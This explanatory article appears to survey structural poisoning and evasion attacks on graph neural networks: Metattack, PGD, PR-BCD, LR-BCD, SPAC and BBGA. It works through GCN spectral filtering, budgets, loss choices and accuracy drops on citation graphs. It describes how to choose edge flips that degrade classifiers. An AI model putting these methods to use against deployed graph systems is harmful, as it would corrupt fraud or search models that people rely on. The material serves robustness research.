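# Non-targeted structural attacks on graph neural networks, and spectral filtering as a defence

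## Graph neural networks, graph frequencies and the attacker's problem

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. The network computes an output for each node from that node's own features and those of its neighbours. Chemists apply GNNs to molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and other uses include social networks, citation networks and web search. Because the output depends on the edges, anyone who can add or remove edges can change it. A structural attack changes the edges and leaves the features as they are. It is non-targeted, or global, if the attacker wants to lower accuracy across the whole test set and does not care which nodes are misclassified. As a defence, spectral filtering separates the information on a graph by how sharply it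 varies between neighbours, and passes only part of it to the classifier.

*Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways such attacks could arise in practice. Criminal accomplices can look respectable by trading with people who have good credit, and phishing sites can climb the search rankings by obtaining links from high-quality sites.

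Most of the research concerns node classification. In the citation graph Cora, for example, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, the features record which words a paper contains, and the class is the paper's subject. The classes of a few papers are known, and the graph neural network predicts the rest.

### One layer of a GCN

The standard undefended model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Write A for the adjacency matrix, whose entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise, and d for a node's degree, its number of neighbours. The GCN first gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself. It then divides each entry of the matrix by √((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)), so that nodes with many neighbours do not swamp the others. With S for the resulting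 matrix, one layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here H has one row of numbers per node and starts as the feature matrix X. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) breaks the layer into three steps. Multiplying by S replaces each node's row with a weighted average of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by W mixes the columns, and σ then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. Only the averaging uses the edges, so an attacker who changes edges affects the model only through S. Without the averaging, the layer is an ordinary layer of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that processes each node separately.

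A GCN usually has two such layers, the second ending in a softmax function that turns the numbers into class probabilities. Two layers let information travel two edges, or hops. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the averaging. When Wu and colleagues removed the nonlinear functions between layers, which reduces a K-layer network to a linear classifier on the smoothed features SᴷX, accuracy on citation and social networks stayed comparable.

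### Frequencies on a graph

The effect of the averaging is easier to see if we ignore self-loops for now. The normalised adjacency, Â, is the adjacency matrix with each entry (i, j) divided by √(dᵢdⱼ). The normalised Laplacian is L = I − Â, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. L and  have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ for L has eigenvalue 1 − λ for Â. The eigenvalues of L lie between 0 and 2, so those of  lie between −1 and 1.

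Now take a signal x, meaning one number per node (a single feature, say), and measure how much it varies across edges:

$$x^{\top} L\, x \;=\; \sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)} \left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^{2}$$

*Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily* (2022) explains that this sum is near 0 when adjacent nodes generally have similar values. For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum equals the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with λ near 0 therefore change little along edges, and those with λ near 2 tend to flip sign between adjacent nodes. This is why the eigenvalues are treated as frequencies.

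A graph filter is a function g(λ) that sets how strongly each frequency λ passes through. One way to apply it is to write the signal x as a sum of eigenvectors, multiply each coefficient by g(λ) and add the results. This is slow on large graphs, because the time needed to compute the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Polynomial filters avoid that computation. If g is a polynomial of degree K, the filtered signal is a weighted sum of x, Lx, L²x and so on up to Lᴷx, so its value at each node depends only on nodes at most K hops away. Huang and colleagues use three simple filters. The low-pass filter 2 − λ passes frequencies near 0 most strongly, the high-pass filter λ passes those near 2 most strongly, and the mid-pass filter λ(2 − λ) peaks at 1.

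As an example, consider a graph with six nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and belong to one class, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form a triangle and belong to the other, and no edge connects the two triangles. Every node has two neighbours, so each edge has the entry 1/2 in Â. Â has the eigenvalue 1 twice and −1/2 four times, so the frequency 0 occurs twice and 3/2 four times. The vectors at frequency 0 are constant on each triangle, and they include s = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which separates the classes. The vectors at frequency 3/2 describe differences inside a triangle, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

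Suppose that the only feature is s plus some noise: x = (2.0, 1.3, −0.3, −1.6, 0.2, −1.6). A classifier that goes by the sign gets nodes 3 and 5 wrong. Multiplying by Â applies the filter 1 − λ, which keeps the class part whole and multiplies the noise by −1/2. The result is (0.5, 0.85, 1.65, −0.7, −1.6, −0.7), and all six signs are right. With the GCN's self-loops, every entry within a triangle is 1/3, the noise is multiplied by 0, and one step returns s exactly. The high-pass filter λ would do the reverse, multiplying the class part by 0 and the noise by 3/2. (The noise in this example averages out within each triangle. An error common to all three nodes of a triangle is itself a low frequency, and no low-pass filter would remove it.)

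The example works because every edge joins nodes of the same class. The tendency of edges to do this is called homophily, and the tendency to join nodes of different classes is called heterophily. On a homophilous graph, class labels seldom change along edges, so they are mostly a low-frequency signal. A low-pass filter keeps that signal and averages out the peculiarities of single nodes. Huang and colleagues note that a high-pass filter suits graphs whose neighbours have similar features but belong to different classes, where the aim is to distinguish neighbours from each other.

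*Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) splits the node features of three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, into frequencies, rebuilds them from only the lowest ones, and trains a two-layer MLP on the result. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest fifth of the spectrum. On Cora, including the high frequencies only lowered accuracy. The gap between the MLP and a graph-based model was smaller on Citeseer and Pubmed than on Cora. The paper also derives the GCN's filter from a denoising problem, in which the goal is to find a signal that stays close to the observed features and varies little along edges. The optimal filter for this problem is 1/(1 + λ), and the GCN's filter, 1 − λ, is its first-order approximation. If the true features are low-frequency, as the paper assumes, each application of the filter removes more noise but also distorts the true signal slightly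 more.

The function 1 − λ is only partly a low-pass filter. At λ = 2 it equals −1, so the highest frequency passes at full strength with its sign reversed. *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) describes the function as low-pass on the range 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 2. Self-loops largely fix this, because they lower the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, as Wu and colleagues prove. On Cora it falls from 2 to about 1.5, where the filter's strength is only a half. The reduction can be smaller on other graphs. If a graph's nodes form two groups, with edges only between the groups and d neighbours for every node, the largest eigenvalue with self-loops is 2d/(d + 1), which is 1.8 for nine neighbours. Homophilous citation graphs are very different from this example, but it shows that the degree to which a GCN is low-pass depends on the graph.

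Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that GCNs have a low-pass bias but reject the usual Fourier explanation for it. Frequencies in sound or images depend on shifting a signal along a line or a grid, and a general graph has no such shift. They also object that a shrinking eigenvalue describes the Laplacian and does not by itself establish how strongly the averaging step passes each component. They would rather derive the bias from message passing, because adding a node's features to its neighbours' average smooths them much as adding successive samples smooths a sound.

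The answer to the objection about eigenvalues is that S is the identity minus the Laplacian of the graph with self-loops, so it multiplies each eigenvector of that Laplacian by 1 − λ, whatever the eigenvectors are called. The point about shifts still stands, because "frequency" on a graph means variation across edges, and intuitions from audio that need more than this may not carry over.

### What the attacker may do

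An attacker replaces A with a changed matrix A′. The usual limit is a budget of Δ edges:

$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The left-hand side counts the entries where the two matrices differ. The budget is multiplied by 2 because A is symmetric, so each edge appears twice. For global attacks, researchers usually state the budget as a percentage of the graph's edges. For example, *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses 5% and 10%.

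The budget is a proxy for requiring that an attack be hard to notice and leave the true classes unchanged. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) imposes no other constraint. Some earlier work also required the distribution of degrees to stay much the same, but this made a negligible difference to how well attacks work. A budget that only counts changes lets the attacker join any two nodes in the graph equally easily, whereas somebody who controls a handful of accounts on a social network has far less freedom.

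In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Let f be the model with weights θ, y the labels, and ℓ_attack a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the model's error on the test nodes. The problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big)$$

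with A′ inside the budget. The inner problem is the victim's training on the changed graph. Every candidate A′ leads to different weights, so the attacker has to anticipate the outcome of training as well as the model's response to the new edges. Zügner and Günnemann tackled this two-level form directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019).

An evasion attack comes after training. The weights θ* come from the clean graph and stay fixed, and one level remains:

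$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\,y\big)$$

again within the budget. This is easier for the attacker, but still far from easy. The version of Cora common in attack experiments has 2,485 nodes, hence about 3.1 million pairs of nodes whose edge the attacker could insert or delete. A 5% budget allows 253 changes, and the number of ways to choose them has more than a thousand digits. Practical attacks therefore settle for approximations, most of which follow gradients of the attack score.

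*Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) expresses the attacker's aim as a set of target nodes, which contains one node for a targeted attack and the entire test set for a non-targeted attack. The attacker's budget also depends on the type of attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues set it relative to the target node's degree when there is a single target, and relative to the total number of edges in the graph when the attack is global.

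The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the data. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A surrogate-based attacker computes the changes on a stand-in model, often a GCN without its nonlinear functions, and hopes that they also harm the real model. In *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker does not see the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, so some of the labels y in the formulas have to be guessed. Surrogate-based attacks are arguably the more realistic threat, since few real adversaries know everything about a model, but withstanding them is weak evidence that a defence works. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist, and an attack that ignores the defence can leave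 that limit much too high. A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a prediction.

Finally, settings differ in whether the test nodes are in the graph during training. In the transductive setting they are. For example, Kipf and Welling's GCN trains with the features and citations of every paper in Cora, but without most of the labels. In the inductive setting the test nodes arrive later. Mujkanovic and colleagues pair poisoning mainly with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning. This makes sense because a transductive defender facing evasion has already seen the clean graph, including the test nodes, and could store the predictions made then. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) treats the transductive setting as a problem for research on robustness against evasion.

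### Benchmark graphs, and when to give up on the edges

The same few graphs recur throughout this literature. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Polblogs is a network of political blogs in two classes, with no node features. Attack experiments often keep only a graph's largest connected component, as *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) does, so the same graph can be reported with two different sizes. The full sizes and the accuracies below come from Kipf and Welling, and the sizes in attack experiments come from Huang and colleagues.

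| Graph | Full graph (nodes / edges) | In attack experiments (nodes / edges) | Classes | GCN accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 / 5,429 | 2,485 / 5,069 | 7 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 / 4,732 | 2,110 / 3,668 | 6 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 / 44,338 | – | 3 | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| Polblogs | – | 1,222 / 16,714 | 2 | – | – |

Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, has 2,995 nodes. Huang and colleagues list it with 4,208 edges and five classes, but both counts look doubtful, as it is usually listed with seven classes. The arXiv graph, with about 170,000 nodes, is much larger than the rest, and few defences can run on it.

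Reducing Citeseer to one component removes more than a third of its nodes. The training sets also differ. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled nodes per class, while Huang and colleagues and Mujkanovic and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes. Clean accuracies from the two setups therefore cannot be compared to within a percentage point. The same percentage budget also allows more changes per node in graphs where nodes have more neighbours. A budget of 5% of the edges allows about one change for every ten nodes on Cora, but about seven for every ten on Polblogs, where a node has 27 neighbours on average.

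The last column of the table gives the accuracy of an MLP, which uses the features and ignores the edges, so structural attacks cannot affect it. On a clean graph, using the edges raises accuracy by 26 points on Cora, 24 on Citeseer and fewer than 8 on Pubmed. Once an attack has pushed a GNN's accuracy below the MLP's, it is better to discard the graph and classify from the features alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues' measure of robustness to global attacks therefore only counts attack budgets up to the point where a model's accuracy falls to the MLP's. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) also uses an MLP as a reference point in its experiments on larger graphs. A defence is not useful if it is more accurate than an attacked GCN but less accurate than an MLP. The comparison requires an MLP trained on the same labelled nodes, and it is not possible on Polblogs, which has no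 node features.

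## How attackers choose which edges to change

The crudest way to choose edges is at random. On Cora so few pairs of nodes have an edge that, if every pair is equally likely, more than 99.8% of random flips insert one. Random insertions do some harm, because most of them join papers on different subjects. (With seven classes of equal size, about six random pairs in seven would do so.)

DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", randomly chooses between deleting and inserting an edge for each change. It deletes only edges within a class and inserts only edges between classes. Zügner and Günnemann use it as a baseline in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. The attacker needs the true class of every node, including the test nodes, which few real attackers would have. But DICE needs no model, and its running time grows only with the number of changes,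 so it runs on graphs of any size.

DICE's weakness is that it ignores how each change will affect the classifier's predictions. Adding one neighbour from another class hardly affects the prediction for a paper with thirty neighbours from its own class, but could overturn it for a paper with two. DICE picks both kinds of paper equally often. Most stronger attacks first use gradients to estimate the effect of changing each edge.

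### Metattack

Later papers usually call Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack Metattack. The attacker sees the graph, the node features and the training labels, but not the victim's architecture or weights, so it uses a surrogate model in the victim's place. The surrogate is a linearized two-layer GCN, softmax(S²XW).

To count an edge's effect on the learned weights as well as on the averages, Metattack unrolls the training, which means that it treats all the training steps as one long calculation and differentiates through it. With ordinary gradient descent and a step size α, each training step is

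$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

After T steps, the derivative of the attack score with respect to the graph has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

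The second equation carries the effect of the graph from one training step to the next. The whole derivative is called the meta-gradient, a term from meta-learning, where researchers differentiate through training to tune settings such as the starting weights. The attacker instead changes the graph to make the trained model worse.

A small example shows why the second part matters. Suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 0, and is trained on one node whose only input arrives over an edge of strength a = 1. The model predicts aw for this node, the correct value is 1, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². One training step of size 0.5 gives w = 0.5a = 0.5. A test node that this edge does not reach has input 1, prediction w and correct value 1, so its error is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

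The edge affects the test node only through w. Since dw/da = 0.5, the derivative of the test error with respect to a is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25, so weakening the edge raises the error. Deleting the edge reduces w to 0 and raises the error by 0.375, to 0.5, whereas the derivative gives an estimate of 0.25 for the increase. Gradients describe small changes and an edge flip is a large one, so every gradient-based attack on edges works with estimates of this kind.

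The full procedure is:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start the surrogate again from random weights and train it on the current graph for T steps (100 in the main experiments).
3. Compute the error on the unlabelled nodes, using the guessed labels, and differentiate it with respect to every entry of A.
4. Reverse the sign of the gradient wherever an edge already exists, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
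5. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping any flip that would leave a node without edges or noticeably alter the distribution of degrees. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker flips one pair at a time because an ordinary gradient step would put small fractions throughout the matrix, and the result would no longer be a graph. The guessed labels in step 1 are called self-training labels. The attacker could instead maximise the error on the training nodes, whose labels are known, assuming that a model with a high training error will also do badly elsewhere. When the attacker could change 5% of the edges, self-training did better on average across the graphs and victim models that Zügner and Günnemann tried. At 10% the two versions were about equal. They also tried a version with the true test labels, which did only slightly better at 5% but clearly better at 10%,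 so wrong guesses do weaken the attack.

Most of Metattack's changes follow the same rule as DICE. On Cora-ML, about 71% were insertions between classes and 15% were deletions within a class. Metattack does far more damage than DICE with the same number of changes, so its advantage must come from which of these edges it selects. It is less clear what distinguishes those edges. Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with ordinary ones by path length, node degree and centrality, and found that the inserted edges were only slightly more likely to join distant nodes with few neighbours.

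The main limits are computation and memory. The attacker needs a gradient for each of the n² entries of the matrix, has to store the weights from every training step, and must repeat the whole calculation for every flip. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes. They also propose a simpler version, which adds up the plain gradients at each training step without differentiating through the training. It needs less memory and is often, but not always, weaker. An even simpler version treats the final weights as constants, but it did hardly any harm to the network.

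The attacker does not need the whole graph. When Zügner and Günnemann computed the changes on a part containing 30% of the nodes and applied them to the full graph, the error rate still rose in most cases. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies meta-gradients to link prediction, a different task in which the model predicts which pairs of nodes have an edge.

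### Edges as probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, consider all the pairs at once. Their basic attack is for evasion, and the attacker knows the model's weights. Each pair of nodes gets a number p between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it. While the search runs, the model receives a graph with fractional edges. A pair without an edge gets an edge of weight p, and an existing edge keeps weight 1 − p. This makes the attack score a smooth function of the probabilities, so the attacker can use gradients in the usual way:

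$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \eta\,\nabla_p\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the probabilities back within the budget Δ. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although in this notation the attacker uses gradient ascent.

The projection first raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. If the total still exceeds the budget Δ, it subtracts the same number μ from all the original values and limits them to the same range again, with μ chosen so that the total is exactly Δ. For example, if the budget is one edge and a gradient step has produced the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) for three node pairs, the total is 1.7, and subtracting μ = 0.25 gives (0.65, 0.35, 0). On a real graph, the attacker finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes very few steps.

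Finally, the attacker has to turn the probabilities into an actual graph. Xu and colleagues use them to draw several random sets of flips, reject the sets that exceed the budget, and keep the one that does the most damage. In the example, about 23% of the draws would flip both remaining pairs and be rejected. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* adds one more candidate set, the Δ pairs with the highest probabilities.

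Unlike methods that flip one edge at a time, PGD can revise its early choices, because every probability can rise or fall until the search ends. However, it optimises the score on a graph with fractional edges, while the victim model is given a graph sampled from those probabilities. The sampled graph can be much less harmful than the fractional one if many probabilities end up near 0.5, though the difference is small if most end up close to 0 or 1. PGD also needs a model that is at least approximately differentiable, and like Metattack it stores a value for every pair of nodes.

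For poisoning, Xu and colleagues propose a min-max attack. In the notation used so far, the problem is

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\theta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big)$$

The attacker alternates between a gradient step that improves the weights on the current graph and a projected step that makes the graph worse for those weights. The attacker doesn't have to store anything from earlier training steps, so this takes much less memory per step than a meta-gradient.

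The alternating search also solves a somewhat different problem from the two-level one. Its victim and attacker share a single loss, whereas in the two-level problem the victim minimises the error on the training nodes and the attacker targets the error on the test nodes. A real victim will also train from scratch on the finished graph, and may end up with weights that the search never reached. The loss is not convex in the weights, so the search is not guaranteed to find a solution even to its own problem. Later attacks such as Meta-PGD combine projected steps with unrolled training.

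### Attacks on large graphs

Storing a value for every pair of nodes quickly becomes impractical as graphs grow. On the arXiv graph, the full adjacency matrix takes 115 GB, while a list of the edges takes 23 MB. For Products, which has 2.4 million nodes, the full matrix would take 24 TB. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler and colleagues avoid this by considering only a small random block of pairs at a time.

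In projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), the attacker draws a random block of b node pairs and gives each a flip probability close to zero. In each round, the attacker takes a gradient step and applies a projection, as in PGD, but only for the pairs in the block. The projection sets many of the probabilities back to zero, and the attacker replaces those pairs with new random ones. If more than half of the block is still in use, the attacker drops the pairs with the lowest probabilities until half of it is free. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs and uses the remaining rounds to refine the probabilities of those left. If the block contained all pairs and none were replaced, PR-BCD would be ordinary PGD.

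On a large graph, the attacker never considers most of the node pairs. With a block of one million pairs and 50 rounds of replacement, the search covers at most 50 million of the 14 billion pairs in the arXiv graph, or about 0.35%. This is enough for a strong attack, presumably because many different edges would do similar damage. PR-BCD matches PGD on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes. Block size matters more on larger graphs, but extra rounds can make up for a small block.

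The greedy version, GR-BCD, spreads the budget over the rounds and in each round flips the node pairs that have the largest gradients in the block. It needs no step size, and the block can be smaller than the budget. But it seldom reverses a flip, which Geisler and colleagues consider its biggest drawback, especially against models other than the GCN.

The table compares the computational requirements that they and Zügner and Günnemann give, excluding those of running the model itself. Here n is the number of nodes, Δ the budget, b the block size, E the number of rounds and T the number of training steps. The second row is a simple evasion attack that repeatedly flips the node pair with the largest gradient and recomputes the gradients.

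| Attack | Memory grows with | Time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Δ | Δ |
| Greedy gradient attack | n² | Δ · n² |
| Metattack | n² + T · number of weights | Δ · T · n² |
| PGD | n² | E · n² |
| PR-BCD | b | E · b log b |
| GR-BCD | b | E · b |

On the arXiv graph, training a model and running 500 rounds of PR-BCD against it took less than two minutes in total. The limit is then the model's own memory use, since training a three-layer GCN on the Products graph already takes about 30 GB.

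### Why the choice of loss matters

Accuracy only changes when a prediction flips, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has to maximise a smooth loss instead. Many global attacks use the average cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This is a natural choice for attacking a single node, but when thousands of nodes share a budget, much of it can go to nodes that the model already misclassifies.

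Consider three nodes in a problem with two classes. Let a node's margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, before the softmax. Node A has m = −3 and is already misclassified, node B has m = 0.5 and is barely correct, and node C has m = 4 and is safely correct. Suppose the attacker can change one edge, and that this lowers the margin of whichever node the edge touches by 1. A gradient-based attacker uses the change on the node whose loss rises fastest as its margin falls. For cross-entropy, which with two classes equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), this rate is 1/(1 + eᵐ). For the loss −tanh(m), which Geisler and colleagues call the tanh margin, it is 1 − tanh²(m).

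| Loss | A (m = −3) | B (m = 0.5) | C (m = 4) | The edge goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.02 | A |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 | B or C |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.02 | B |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.001 | B |

With cross-entropy, the edge moves A's margin from −3 to −4. This raises the loss, but the model still classifies two of the three nodes correctly. A larger budget makes this worse, because the rate for A rises to 0.98 and the attacker uses the next edge on A too. With the tanh margin loss, the edge moves B's margin from 0.5 to −0.5, so the model classifies only C correctly.

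The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, stops at zero once a node is misclassified. This avoids wasting edges on A, but it treats B and C alike, and an edge spent on C achieves nothing. Masked cross-entropy is the average cross-entropy over the nodes that are still correct. (The table leaves out the division by their number, which does not affect the choice.)

Geisler and colleagues observed the same thing on real graphs. When they attacked a single-layer GCN on Pubmed with a budget of 1% of the edges, optimising cross-entropy used much of that budget on misclassified nodes. In some runs the loss kept rising while the accuracy recovered almost to its clean level. They also prove that attacking correctly classified nodes in order of increasing margin is optimal if the nodes do not influence each other and a larger margin always takes more edges to overcome.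 Neither assumption holds exactly, since one inserted edge affects both of its endpoints and often their neighbours. But on Cora-ML, one edge change was enough to misclassify each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins.

In the example, masked cross-entropy leads to the same choice as the tanh margin, and it works well for greedy attacks. With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora-ML, a greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% using cross-entropy and to 64.1% using the masked version. But with PGD, the masked version was no better than plain cross-entropy. It lowered accuracy to 73.6%, compared with 72.0% for plain cross-entropy and 66.2% for the tanh margin.

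The reason is that the projection subtracts μ from every probability in each round, and once a node is misclassified, its masked loss has no gradient to raise the probabilities of the edges responsible. After a few rounds, those edges have lost enough weight that the node is classified correctly again, and the attack has to start over on it. The tanh margin still has a slope just below zero, so the attack pushes the node well past the boundary before moving on. In the example, a second edge might therefore go to B again, which uses some of the budget but makes the misclassification more likely to last.

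The differences between the losses shrink as the budget grows, and the tanh margin is not always the most damaging. Geisler and colleagues also computed changes on a GCN and applied them to models with a robust form of averaging. With PGD and a 10% budget, cross-entropy then did about one percentage point more damage than the tanh margin, probably because different nodes lie close to the decision boundaries of the GCN and the other models. *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* also focuses on nodes near the decision boundary, giving priority to those with small positive margins when poisoning.

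### A limit for each node

All these attacks have a budget for the graph as a whole, so an attacker can use much of it on one neighbourhood. On Cora-ML, a node has 5.68 neighbours on average. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* puts a 5% budget there at 798 changes. This figure seems to count each edge in both directions, since 5% of the 7,981 edges is 399, but even 399 changes could replace all the neighbours of dozens of nodes. If a paper loses all its citations and receives new ones from another field, it is doubtful that its old label is still correct.

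The paper therefore introduces locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent, or LR-BCD, and describes it as the first attack on many nodes at once that limits both the total number of changes and the number at each node. With Δᵢ for the limit at node i, the constraints are

$$\sum_{i<j} p_{ij} \le \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j} p_{ij} \le \Delta_i \quad\text{for every node } i$$

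The extra limits make the projection harder. In PR-BCD, subtracting one number from all the probabilities is enough, but here every pair counts towards the limits of two nodes, and a number that suits one node may be too large or too small for another. A simple way to respect all the limits is to go through the pairs from highest to lowest probability, lowering each where necessary to fit what remains of its two endpoints' limits and the overall budget. Suppose node u is limited to one change and the candidates are u–v with probability 0.9, u–w with 0.8 and x–y with 0.3. Then u–v keeps its 0.9, u–w falls to 0.1 and x–y keeps its 0.3. This method is fast but may not find the best combination.

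Like PR-BCD, LR-BCD uses the model's gradients, so it needs the same knowledge. Its limit per node makes the changes less drastic, but the attacker can still change edges anywhere in the graph. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, point out that changing existing edges takes permissions that an attacker may not have. In a node injection attack such as theirs, the attacker instead adds new nodes and connects them to existing ones, like fake accounts on a social network. Their attack targets single nodes.

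### Attacks that need no labels

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, do without labels, features and a model. Their attack, SPAC, uses only the graph, and tries to change the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian as much as possible:

$$\max_{A'}\;\big\lVert \mathrm{eig}(L) - \mathrm{eig}(L') \big\rVert_2$$

Here eig(L) is the list of eigenvalues in increasing order, and L′ is the Laplacian of the changed graph. The argument is that a GCN applies roughly the filter 1 − λ, so a large change in the eigenvalues greatly changes how strongly the filter passes each component. As in PGD, the attack optimises probabilities for the edge flips, then samples from them.

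Computing the eigenvalues is the slowest step, since the time grows with n³. The faster version of SPAC uses only some of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and estimates how they move instead of recomputing them each time. For an eigenvalue λ that occurs once and has an eigenvector u of length 1, a small change in the Laplacian moves it by about uᵀ(L′ − L)u. With these estimates, the time grows with n². This is still slow for a large graph, but the attacker can prepare everything without access to the victim model. Lin and colleagues also show how an attacker with access can add the spectral distance to an ordinary white-box attack.

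The spectral distance is an imperfect measure of damage because it ignores the eigenvectors. The graph in the earlier example has two separate triangles, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 in one class and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. If an attacker rewires it so that the triangles are 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5, 6, the eigenvalues don't change, so the spectral distance is zero. But averaging now gives nodes 3 and 4 the wrong sign.

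With a budget of one edge on the same graph, SPAC would delete an edge inside a triangle, which gives a distance of 0.71, rather than join nodes 3 and 4, which gives 0.41. This is an odd choice because the deletion leaves the classes completely separate, while joining nodes 3 and 4 connects them. The graph is too small to show how well SPAC does on Cora, but it does show that any success must come from a link between eigenvalues and accuracy that holds on real graphs but not on all graphs.

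The black-box gradient attack, or BBGA, also needs no true labels, but it still uses the surrogate's gradients. The attacker first groups the nodes by spectral clustering, which uses the graph's low-frequency eigenvectors to find sets of nodes with many edges among them. The attacker then trains the surrogate using the group numbers as labels. These numbers need not match the names of the real classes, because the attacker only needs to know which nodes probably belong together.

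BBGA also addresses Metattack's bias towards edges that touch training nodes. In tests on Cora, more than 95% of Metattack's changes involved at least one training node. With 10% of the nodes in the training set, only about 19% of random pairs would do so. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* reports the same bias. It arises because the model's weights depend on the training nodes, and edges near those nodes influence the weights most. A defender can exploit this, for example by adding the validation nodes to the training set.

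A BBGA attacker does not know which nodes the victim will train on, so it spreads the changes more evenly. It does this by training the surrogate in k folds, each using a different part of the nodes as the training set. The attack still depends on the groups resembling the real classes. If two fields cite each other so heavily that they end up in one group, the attacker has no reason to add edges between them, even though those edges might do the most harm.

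## How far accuracy falls, and why

On a citation graph, an attacker who can change a quarter of the edges can lower an ordinary GCN's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. Huang and colleagues measured this in 2023 by poisoning graphs with Metattack, training a GCN on the result and averaging ten runs at each attack budget.

| Graph | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
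| Cora | 83.5% | 76.6% | 70.4% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 47.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 70.9% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 56.9% |
| Github | 72.9% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |

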